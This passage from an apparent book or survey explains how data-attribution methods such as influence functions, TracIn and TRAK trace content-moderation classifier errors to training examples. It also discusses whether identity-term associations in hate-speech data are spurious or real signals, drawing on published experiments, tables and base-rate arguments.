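Another family of methods does retrain, but on random subsets of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022. The researchers train many models, each on a different subset, and record each model's output for the test post. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list of examples that each model saw:

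predicted output = b + Σ over examples i of c_i × (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The coefficient c_i is the example's influence on the output. For example, if models trained on a comment scored "I am a gay man" 0.02 higher on average than otherwise similar models that weren't, the comment's coefficient would be about 0.02. This method comes closer to the ideal test than a gradient-based formula, but it requires training many models.

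TRAK (2023) approximates the same result with much less computation. It treats a trained network as a linear model near its final weights, compresses the long gradients by random projection, and averages the estimates over a few trained models. In *f-INE*, TRAK did much worse than TracIn at finding mislabelled digits, although that test only measures how well a method finds labels that look wrong, not how well it finds the examples that caused a particular error.

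### Veiled offences among the harmless examples

Han and Tsvetkov applied these methods to moderation to look for the source of false negatives. Jigsaw's Perspective gave low toxicity scores to many veiled offences, such as "But he can never be a *real* girl". Perspective's training data were private, so Han and Tsvetkov trained a student model to copy its decisions on posts that people had rated for offensiveness.

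The student learned from 12,000 posts. Perspective had correctly flagged 2,000 openly offensive posts and passed 8,000 harmless ones. It had also passed the other 2,000, which were veiled offences, so they entered the training set with the label "harmless". The veiled offences and the truly harmless posts had the same average Perspective score, about 0.17. The student made the same error, catching 97.2% of open offences in the test set but only 1.2% of veiled ones.

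Han and Tsvetkov then took 100 other veiled offences and asked which training examples had led the student to pass them. They ranked the 10,000 posts labelled harmless in several ways and counted the veiled offences near the top of each ranking. Two of the methods are simple baselines: text similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of the posts, and plain training loss, which ranks posts by how badly the model fits their labels and does not use the 100 offences.

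| Ranking method | Veiled offences in the top 500 | In the top 1,000 | In the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Text similarity | 162 | 303 | 570 |
| Plain training loss | 267 | 464 | 775 |
| Influence function | 259 | 472 | 806 |
| Gradient product (TracIn) | 290 | 563 | 961 |

The gradient product did best, and did equally well with only 20 probes. But plain training loss matched the influence function almost exactly and beat it in the top 500, so a team that only wants to find wrong labels might start with the loss, which training calculates anyway.

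The researchers then retrained the student on corrected labels. In one version, they used the human ratings to fix the wrong labels among the top 2,000. In the other, they flipped all 2,000 labels to "offensive" without checking them, which saves labour but mislabels the harmless posts.

| Training labels | Veiled offences caught | Open offences caught | Harmless posts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 97.2% | 99.6% |
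| Fixed, plain training loss | 26.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Fixed, influence function | 28.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Fixed, gradient product | 37.5% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Flipped, plain training loss | 41.5% | 99.4% | 85.2% |
| Flipped, influence function | 41.7% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| Flipped, gradient product | 51.1% | 99.5% | 87.6% |
| All labels correct | 76.0% | 98.2% | 94.8% |

With the gradient product, fixing labels raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.4%, and flipping them raised it to 12.4%. Most platforms could not accept a rate of 12.4%, because harmless posts vastly outnumber veiled abuse. Some increase is unavoidable, though, since the rate was 5.2% even with every label correct.

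Recall rose roughly in line with the number of labels fixed, whichever method found them. Text similarity found 570 wrong labels, and the model retrained with those fixed caught 16.9% of veiled offences. The gradient product found 961, and the model retrained with those fixed caught 37.5%. The methods seem to have helped mainly by finding more wrong labels, and the results give little sign that the labels they found mattered much more than the ones they missed.

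The experiment shows that attribution can help correct a text classifier, but the conditions were favourable. A fifth of the posts labelled harmless were veiled offences, whereas on a real site the share would be tiny. The student also had its own training data, so the results do not identify which of Perspective's private examples caused the original blind spot. The top-ranked posts were not always relevant. For a probe about women's chastity, text similarity returned a harmless question about sexual harassment, and the gradient product returned a slight against gay people.

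### Labels flipped on purpose

Han and Tsvetkov's wrong labels came from a real model's mistakes. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) instead added wrong labels deliberately. They took images of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours. They then trained a small network and calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the network got wrong.

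At the chosen threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. Someone checking the flagged images would find roughly 1,070 flipped labels and 40 correct ones.

Chest X-rays were much harder. The team relabelled 20% of the images showing fluid around the lungs as having none, and trained a larger network. The flipped images still tended to have higher influence, but many correctly labelled ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. The larger network may not have learned the task well, and the team calculated the Hessian only for its last layer.

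This method needs test images with trustworthy labels, and such labels are harder to get for posts than for digits. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a language model's refusals to its training data, warns that its results reflect any bias in the evaluation labels.

The flipped labels in the digit experiment were also chosen at random within one class, unlike skewed labels in moderation. When raters share a misreading, the model can learn the wrong labels as a rule and fit them easily, so none looks like an outlier. Methods that look for outliers, such as those using plain loss or an example's influence on itself, may then miss the labels that matter most. Measuring influence on trusted test posts should work better, but the digit experiment doesn't test that.

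### Naming a group instead of a comment

A ranked list of 2,000 comments leaves an engineer to work out what they have in common. A system called Gopher tries to do that automatically. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, designed it to describe groups of training examples in terms like "women aged 45 or over". It scores each group by the share of the model's bias that disappears without it:

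responsibility of a group = (bias of the original model − bias of the model trained without the group) ÷ bias of the original model

Gopher then divides the group's responsibility by its share of the training data, so that small groups with large effects rank highest. To avoid checking every possible description of a group, Gopher starts with single conditions and combines them. It drops descriptions that cover too few examples, and keeps a combination only if it has more responsibility than either of its parts. Influence functions estimate responsibility during the search, and retraining gives the true figure for the top-ranked groups.

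Pradhan and colleagues tried data attribution on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. A classifier trained on the data to predict credit risk treated older and younger people differently. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the data, and retraining without them reduced the measured bias by 55.2%. Bias was measured as the gap between the age groups in how often they received favourable decisions, whether or not those decisions were right, so a smaller gap does not prove that the classifier made fewer mistakes.

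A second dataset wrongly recorded married people's household income as their individual income. It also included more married men than married women, so a model trained on it linked being male to high income. Leaving out all the married people, about 47% of the data, removed the bias almost completely. Gopher did not list married people among its top explanations because the group was so large. An engineer who reads only the top few groups can therefore miss a fault that affects much of the data.

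Gopher works on tables with columns such as age and education, which posts lack. A platform could add columns from its own records, such as the topic, the sampling method, the team of raters and the version of the guidelines. The search might then return "comments from heated arguments, labelled under the old guidelines", which points directly to a human decision. Nobody has yet shown that this works for moderation, and the estimates may be unreliable for the networks that platforms use. Pradhan and colleagues found that influence functions greatly underestimated the effect of removing a group, even with a small neural network.

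### Toxic data in language models

Recent work on attribution is mostly about chatbots, and the usual task is to find the training examples that make a model produce unsafe text. That task differs from explaining a moderation error, but it tests the same methods on larger models and similar material.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats and trained language models on the mixture. Each attribution method then ranked the training examples by their influence on other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every safe one.

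| Method | Ordinary chats only | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a moderation model | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a moderation model | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Text similarity (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient similarity (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS, a refined gradient method (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Influence function (Llama 3.2, 1B) | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The attribution methods did worse than simple text similarity on the 8B model, and all of them performed worse when the data contained look-alikes. They often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples because the two are similar. The look-alikes barely affected the moderation models. For an engineer tracing the flag on "I am a gay man", the look-alikes would be correctly labelled comments about gay people, and the method has to separate these from the mislabelled ones.

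Running a moderation model over the training data is no substitute for data attribution if that model shares the bias under investigation. It also can't detect a fault that lies in the pattern of labels and not in the text. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested such a case with DABUF, a gradient method. They added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations. The trained model was less likely to recognise women than men as physicians.

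For the Llama model, DABUF's 100 highest-ranked examples included 61 of the 150 biased ones. A general-purpose text similarity tool's top 100 included 50, but its full ranking was far worse, with an area under the curve of 0.09 against DABUF's 0.47. After the team removed each method's top 100 and retrained, the gap between men and women fell from 0.16 to 0.14 with DABUF but rose to 0.28 with text similarity. A model trained without the biased examples had a gap of 0.04. DABUF worked better on a second model, Gemma, where it reduced the gap from 0.08 to 0.02.

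On unsafe chats, DABUF ranked the hidden examples better than WildGuard on one dataset (0.52 against 0.45) but worse on another (0.74 against 0.86). Pan and colleagues also retrained models without each method's top 100 examples, and report that removing DABUF's made the models safer than removing any rival's. For one model and dataset, the advantage over the best rival was a single test prompt out of 30. DABUF also depended partly on moderation models. Tracing long unsafe answers directly gave poor results, so the team first had Llama Guard and human reviewers find some unsafe training examples, then searched for others like them.

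Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-GUIDE* that ordinary influence functions were almost useless for tracing toxic output to training data. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the documents scored as most influential on toxic output, and retrained it. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably less fluent.

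One problem was that common words and punctuation earned high scores because they help a model write anything at all, toxic or not. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless text:

adjusted score = influence on toxic text − influence on harmless text

They scored single tokens instead of whole documents, then trained new models with a penalty for predicting the highest-scoring tokens. For the same small model, the worst toxicity score per prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.56 to 0.10. Filtering out toxic documents with a classifier reduced it only to 0.34. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because the penalty discourages toxic words while the filter only removes them from the training data. For a larger model, the penalty also clearly reduced fluency.

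The subtraction could also be useful in moderation. An engineer who wants to know why a model flags "I am a gay man" could take each training comment's influence on that post's score and subtract its influence on the scores of real insults that contain "gay". The top-ranked comments would then be those that raise the scores of harmless posts in particular.

Newer methods can search far larger datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one that handles about a million examples by using only the last few layers of the model. The researchers removed the 20% of examples in a public training set whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack, and the method worked better than filtering by a language model. Some of the removed examples looked harmless, including ones in which a software tool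 had failed to run.

### Whether the estimates hold in deep networks

The influence function assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but teams usually stop training large networks earlier. It also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss has many dips. Jørgensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimates became less accurate as networks grew. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that influence scores in language models can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

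Koh and Liang reply that the scores remain informative even when the assumptions fail. Han and Tsvetkov's results partly support this. In a BERT classifier that breaks both assumptions, the 2,000 top-ranked examples contained 806 veiled offences, twice as many as expected by chance. Such a ranking is good enough to decide which labels people should check first, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular comment caused a particular flag.

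A recent method called MAGIC avoids the approximation by working backwards through every step of training to calculate the influence function exactly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks MAGIC's predictions by retraining and finds that their accuracy depends on the training recipe, because the method needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. MAGIC also takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that exact scores require a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each model output, and proposes estimating the scores for many outputs from a limited number of passes. This may make the approach practical for a few dozen disputed posts, but it still requires the full record of how the model was trained.

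### The same data, a different run

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so an example can matter in one run but not in another. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes work that treats an attribution score as a random variable rather than a fixed number. Scores also vary within a run, depending on which checkpoint is used. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, and a later one turned up more trucks.

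How much the variation in attribution scores between training runs matters depends on the purpose. If a user appeals and the platform wants to explain what its current model did, it needs the scores for the run that produced that model. MAGIC suits this case because it holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. If the platform is deciding whether to repair the dataset before training the next model, it needs scores averaged over several runs, because an example that ranks high in only one of ten runs is a poor candidate for repair.

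### Similarity mistaken for cause

Attribution methods often return training examples that resemble the test post, but resemblance alone does not explain the error. A comment about a gay wedding may top the list for "I am a gay man" only because it concerns the same subject. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that plain word-matching search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, and that simple similarity has matched influence functions on text classification.

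Training examples that resemble an error may not have caused it, and those that caused it may not resemble it. Koh and Liang show an image of a seven that made their model less likely to recognise another seven, because the model treated the two as very different. In the biography experiment, text similarity found many of the biased examples, but removing the examples it selected increased the bias. It is sensible to run a similarity search alongside the attribution method. If the two lists are nearly the same, attribution has added little, and only retraining without those examples can show whether they mattered.

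### Errors with thousands of small causes

An error may come from many training examples that each have little effect. By the earlier estimate, about 640 of the Wikipedia training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those were toxic. A model with a single weight for the word would give a comment containing "gay" a score of 370 ÷ 640, or 0.578. Removing one of the toxic comments from the training data would lower the score to 369 ÷ 639, or 0.577, while removing all 370 would lower it to 0.

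Adding up individual scores does not solve the problem, because the effect of removing a group of examples is not the sum of their individual effects. If 200 comments contain the word and half are toxic, the influence function estimates the effect of removing 50 toxic ones as −0.25, but the true effect is −0.29. The mismatch can be far greater in a large network, where examples interact through millions of weights.

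Removing a tenth of the data changed little in Coalson and colleagues' first experiment, but this doesn't show that the causes were widely spread. Filtering with a toxicity classifier cut the same model's toxicity score by 39%, so removing the right documents could make a difference. The influence ranking was probably part of the problem.

A widespread error is best traced to a group of training examples with a shared history, such as all comments from one sampling method or one team of raters. Retraining without each group in turn is feasible because there are dozens of groups rather than hundreds of thousands of comments. Researchers have also removed examples in bulk, after attribution linked them to errors, to improve a model's performance on the subpopulation it serves worst.

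### Examples that were never there

Reading the top-ranked comments can help distinguish label skew from selection skew. If they are friendly comments that raters labelled toxic, the problem is the labels. If they are real insults with correct labels, the more likely problem is a shortage of ordinary comments containing the same word. An attribution list can't show that shortage directly, since it ranks only the examples in the training set.

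Pruthi and colleagues mention a way around this. Their formula needs only an example's gradient at the saved checkpoints, so it also works for comments the model never saw. An engineer could collect a thousand harmless comments containing "gay" and calculate which would have lowered the loss on "I am a gay man" the most. Because this is only a forecast, the engineer would still have to add those comments and retrain to find out whether the false positives go away.

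## Distorted association or real topical signal

Sometimes an engineer reads the training comments behind a wrong flag and finds nothing wrong with them. Suppose every toxic comment that raised a model's score for "gay" is a correctly labeled insult, and the site does receive many such insults. The model has then learned a real association between the word and toxic comments on the site, but it still wrongly flags "I am a gay man".

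A post's subject can be a topical signal, meaning real evidence about whether the post breaks a rule. The model may also have learned a spurious association, which is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but should not decide the label. The same word can be a topical signal and also part of a spurious association.

### Three questions about an association

Three questions are easy to confuse here:

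- Does the association hold only in the training sample? Collecting a second sample by another method helps to answer this.
- Does it hold on the platform? Finding out takes a random sample of the posts that the model will judge. A second dataset may not be enough, because two teams that search for abuse with similar keywords can end up with the same false association.
- Should it decide this post? That depends on the rule and on what else the post contains, so more data cannot settle it.

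Here are the answers for four cases:

| Association | Only in the sample? | True of the platform? | Should it decide the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Almost entirely | Weakly, if at all | No |
| "Gay" and toxicity in Wikipedia comments | Unclear | Possibly | No |
| A reclaimed slur and hate | No | Probably, on many sites | Only together with who says it to whom |
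| A banned organisation's name and praise for it | Probably not | Depends on who uses the site | Only together with what the post says about it |

Wiegand and colleagues judged at most 5% of random tweets about football and sport to be abusive. These topics may have a weak real link to abuse, but that could not justify a classifier that flagged 70% of the tweets. A better training sample would largely fix the problem.

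About 58% of the comments containing "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' training data were toxic, which may be higher than the share on Wikipedia as a whole. But even if a random sample confirmed the figure, "I am a gay man" would still not break any rules.

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, like the friendly variant of the n-word. The text of a post may not reveal who is speaking.

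Suppose a platform forbids praising a banned organisation, and 60% of the posts that name it praise it. A news report that police arrested three of its members also names it. The name is relevant, because praise for an organisation that isn't banned would be allowed, but it doesn't distinguish the report from praise.

Only "football" is a clear case of skewed training data. In the other three cases, a model could make the same errors even after training on a representative sample with correct labels.

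### The argument from base rates

The base rate of a topic is the share of posts about it that break the rule. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) notes that a suspicious correlation may be real, for example because some groups have a higher likelihood of a certain disease. Applied to moderation, the argument for using the topic has six steps:

1. A moderation model should make as few errors as possible.
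2. On this platform, posts about a certain topic break the rule more often than other posts.
3. Knowing that a post is about the topic therefore changes the probability that it breaks the rule.
4. A model that makes the best use of this information makes no more errors on average than one that ignores it.
5. Training data are skewed only if they depart from the posts and judgements that the model should reflect, and these data match both.
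6. So the association is no distortion, and removing it can only make the model worse.

Steps 3 and 4 are mathematics. By Bayes' rule:

odds of harm given topic and wording = odds of harm given topic × (how often harmful posts on the topic use this wording ÷ how often harmless ones do)

Step 5 follows from the definition of skewed training data, so the remaining disputes are whether the total number of errors is the right measure and whether the platform's base rate matches the rate in the training data. If the builders searched for abuse when collecting the data, step 2 may be false or greatly exaggerated, in which case the argument fails there.

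### Fewer errors overall, more for one group

In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000 posts about a minority group, 300 of them harmful, and 10,000 other posts, 500 of them harmful. The wording is openly hostile in 50% of harmful posts and 1% of harmless ones, and ambiguous in 40% of harmful posts and 10% of harmless ones. The remaining posts are mildly worded.

| Posts | Hostile | Ambiguous | Mild |
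|---|---|---|---|
| About the group, harmful | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| About the group, harmless | 7 | 70 | 623 |
| Other, harmful | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Other, harmless | 95 | 950 | 8,455 |

To minimise errors, a model should flag a post when it is more likely harmful than not. A model that doesn't use the topic will flag only the hostile posts, because just 24% of all the ambiguous posts are harmful. One that does will also flag the ambiguous posts about the group, because 63% of those are harmful.

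| Measure | Ignores the topic | Uses the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 502 | 452 |
| False positive rate, posts about the group | 1% | 11% |
| False positive rate, other posts | 1% | 1% |
| False negative rate, posts about the group | 50% | 10% |
| False negative rate, other posts | 50% | 50% |

Using the topic cuts total errors by 10%, but harmless posts about the group are now eleven times as likely to get flagged.

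### Objections and replies

One objection is that the new false positives all fall on posts about one group. A defender of the argument can reply that the group also benefits, because the model catches 120 more harmful posts while wrongly removing 70 more harmless ones. If the harmful posts are attacks on the group, its members may prefer this. But the people whose posts are removed did nothing wrong, and counting errors treats a wrongful removal as no worse than a missed attack. In this example, using the topic is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed harmful post (120 ÷ 70). The platform has to make that judgement, and reporting only the total number of errors hides it.

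Another objection is that a post's wording is usually better evidence than its topic. Suppose a better model correctly judged 90% of the harmful ambiguous posts and 90% of the harmless ones. It would make 19 errors on the ambiguous posts about the group, compared with 70 for the model that relies on the topic. The topic would also no longer change any decision, since the wording would outweigh it. Some posts are too short to contain better evidence, as the defender can point out, but this supports using the topic only for those posts, and a platform could also send them to a human reviewer.

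Base rates also change. If a hostile campaign ends and only 5% of the 1,000 posts about the group are harmful, the ambiguous posts include 20 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones. The model that uses the topic then makes 75 more errors than the one that ignores it. With these wordings, the topic helps only while more than 20% of posts about the group are harmful.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict which Amazon clothing reviews readers found helpful. In the training data, positive reviews were mostly unhelpful and negative ones mostly helpful. When they reversed this pattern in the test data, the classifier did worse than random guessing. They created the reversal deliberately, and a real platform may never see a shift so large.

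A defender can recommend frequent retraining, which works if the platform keeps labelling fresh random samples. Records of past enforcement are less suitable training data because they would partly reflect the old model's flags.

The argument shows that an association can be accurate and useful on average, and that calling such data skewed is a mistake, but not that the model should use the association for every post. An engineer who finds an accurate association behind a false positive should look for the fault in how the model weighs the topic against the rest of the post, or in how heavily the platform chose to penalize each kind of error.

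### Sorting 200 word pieces by hand

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tried to separate useful words from misleading ones, and measured what happened when they stopped a classifier from learning the misleading ones. They called any word that strongly predicts the "hateful" label an artifact, and sorted artifacts into four types:

| Type | Related to a minority identity | Not related |
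|---|---|---|
| Authentic: may carry real information about hate | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "kill", "stupid" |
| Spurious: should not be expected to predict hate | "muslim", "gay", "women" | "people", "country", "RT" (retweet) |

They used about 21,600 English posts from Reddit, 74,500 from Twitter, 27,000 from Gab and 10,400 from Stormfront. They chose datasets whose builders had avoided collecting posts by searching for keywords or users, to limit the kind of skew that linked football to sexism.

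For each platform, the researchers ranked tokens by pointwise mutual information with the hateful label. They then put the scores on a common scale and averaged their logarithms across platforms. This lowered the rank of tokens such as "RT", which predicted hate on only some platforms. Two annotators experienced in hate speech work reviewed the top 200 tokens, with five random example posts for each, and judged whether each token was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority identity.

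Ramponi and Tonelli measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 before discussing their differences and 0.83 afterwards, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They easily resolved simple mistakes, but some word pieces were ambiguous and some disagreements about meaning were real. Because the higher score followed discussion, only the first measures how well the two agreed independently.

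Ramponi and Tonelli call "Muslim" spurious because they judge that a neutral name for a group should not count as evidence of hate when a post is classified. An association can be spurious in this sense and still hold outside the sample. The 200 tokens predicted hate across several platforms, and the Gab and Stormfront posts came from random samples. On Gab, "Muslim" really was a sign of hate.

Next, they trained BERT classifiers on each platform and tested them on all four. In one version, they deleted the spurious identity terms from the training posts, and in another they masked the terms, replacing each with a special token that never appeared in the test posts. The table compares ordinary training with masking. Each figure is an average over the three platforms the classifier was not trained on, and the false positive rate covers only posts containing the identity terms.

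| Training platform | F1, ordinary | F1, masked | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.7 | 62.7 | 15% | 8% |
| Twitter | 64.7 | 62.0 | 37% | 16% |
| Gab | 64.4 | 64.1 | 26% | 10% |
| Stormfront | 61.1 | 59.4 | 16% | 12% |

Across all twelve pairs of training and test platforms, masking cut the false positive rate from 24% to 12% and lowered F1 from 64.0 to 62.0. Deleting the terms instead cut the false positive rate only to 17%, with an F1 of 62.6. Masking the other spurious words, such as "people", hardly changed F1. Training only on the third of the examples that the model found most ambiguous usually worsened performance on other platforms.

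Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that making classifiers fairer reduces their robustness, meaning performance on other platforms. The loss is small on average but reached six points for the classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront. This supports part of the base-rate argument, since identity terms seem to carry information that helps a classifier even on an unfamiliar site. The F1 scores do not show how much of the loss is missed hate against the same groups, which a platform would need to know before accepting the tradeoff.

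The experiment also leaves reclaimed slurs untouched. They count as authentic, so the classifier can still treat them as signs of hate and may flag friendly uses. A word list can identify suspect words, but it can't distinguish friendly from hateful posts that use the same word.

### Should any single word predict a label?

Researchers on language understanding have argued about the same problem in more general terms. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. With two labels, this requires for every word x:

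P(label | x) = 0.5

Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually appears in positive reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. By the same standard, neither "idiot" nor "gay" should predict toxicity on its own.

Gardner and colleagues also model how a biased selection process creates such correlations. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but whoever builds the dataset rejects a negative review containing it with probability r and draws another. Then:

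P(positive | "amazing") = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the result is 67%. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes this figure more precise but doesn't change it. Similarly, adding raters helps only if their biases differ.

The strict position has less force for moderation than it first appears. Gardner and colleagues concede that a model benefits from using the word "amazing" if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. Their objection applies when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language. A platform mainly wants good decisions, so it needs another reason to stop a model from using an informative word.

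Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that two different properties are at stake: whether a word helps to predict the label, and whether changing the word would change the correct label. His toy example consists of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get criticism. With equal numbers of each:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) ÷ 2

The number α measures how strongly food and opinion are correlated. At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. Changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the opinion positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict the opinion but doesn't affect it.

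The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of the positive reviews say that the food "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say that it "was disappointing" and half that it "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" is equally common in both, so the word by itself doesn't predict whether a review is positive. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the opinion every time.

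Counting words cannot separate a distortion from a real signal. "Gay" may be as strongly correlated with toxicity as an ordinary insult, and only someone who understands the moderation rule can explain why the two should be treated differently. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be usefully defined without such knowledge of the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing every word across the labels. They give a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. The set is balanced because each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well only moves the problem to longer phrases, and a dataset with every combination balanced contains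 nothing to learn.

They also think that balancing can remove useful knowledge. Readers fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model needs such defaults when a text gives little context. They would let the model abstain when a default is too risky. They tested a classifier on "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism. Because the classifier had no option to abstain, it labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. A moderation model that abstained on a post could pass it to a human reviewer.

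Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where there is good reason to keep a model from learning the default even if it reflects real text. So although they criticize Gardner and colleagues, their advice is closer to theirs when it comes to identity terms. They still expect balancing to remove only some of the bias.

### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

The name of the banned organisation is relevant to the correct label but doesn't settle it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such cases in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how likely the correct label is to change when the feature changes, and sufficiency is how likely that label is to appear when someone adds the feature. Balkır and colleagues measured both for a classifier's flags rather than for the correct label, and comparing the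 two sets of numbers can reveal a fault. If adding "gay" to harmless posts makes a model flag 70% of them, but careful raters would flag 1%, the word is far more sufficient for the model's flag than for the correct label.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because changing it does not change the opinion. "Football" is similar in a post about sexism. The word "not" and the name of the banned organisation both have high necessity and low sufficiency.

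How to repair an association depends on whether it is distorted or a real topical signal. Joshi and colleagues tested this difference on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They compared an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end, with a necessary one, a large overlap between the words of the two sentences. For each feature, they trained a model only on examples that had it, with balanced labels. The model trained on examples with exclamation marks did about equally well on examples without them. The model trained on examples with high word overlap did badly on examples with little overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

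They then erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Removing the exclamation marks did not significantly change accuracy, while removing word overlap reduced it sharply. By analogy, a platform could safely make its model ignore "football", but a model that ignored the organisation's name could no longer apply the rule. The model would instead need more examples of the name in news reports, criticism and court records.

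This may also explain part of the drop in accuracy that Ramponi and Tonelli found. They define hate speech as an attack on a protected group or its members, so recognising it often requires the group's name.

### Swaps that should change the label

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, point out that it is not always a fault when a score changes after one identity term is swapped for another. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a good model should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

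The researchers trained toxicity classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three ways to make scores equal across groups. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. Another added copies of comments with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged. The last, called counterfactual logit pairing, added a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

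Here g(x) is the model's raw score for a comment before conversion to a probability, x′ is the comment with another identity term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives each model's toxicity score for the harmless sentence "Some people are ...", completed with four different words:

| Model | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
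| Placeholder | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty (λ = 5) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The placeholder equalized the scores for "gay" and "straight" partly by making "straight" look toxic. At the researchers' threshold of 0.5, the model would flag both sentences. The penalty worked much better on these examples. On short harmless comments from another forum, it reduced the average difference between swapped versions from 0.140 to 0.002. For identity terms left out of training, it reduced the difference only from 0.091 to 0.076.

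AUC on ordinary test comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But among comments with identity terms, the models with more equal scores flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones. The penalised model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, while none of the 20 did.

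The particular group therefore mattered in about a third of the new misses. The other 56 may have been borderline comments that the identity term pushed over the threshold in the ordinary model. If so, a lower threshold might recover some of them.

Garg and colleagues also applied the penalty to harmless comments only, expecting asymmetric pairs to be rarer there. It still affected toxic comments, where the average difference between swapped versions fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically. Harmless comments can also form asymmetric pairs, as when "black power" is swapped for "white power".

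*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which make changes that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make small changes that should reverse it. A moderation team needs both. A model should give "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" the same score, but if it scores "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" equally, it fails to make a distinction that the rule requires.

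### Which way causation runs

Even if everyone agrees that a topic should not affect the score, it is not obvious what to measure. Veitch and colleagues define the ideal as counterfactual invariance:

f(post as written with topic z) = f(the same post had its topic been z′)

Nobody can observe the second post, so the paper derives how an invariant model would behave on ordinary data. That behavior depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

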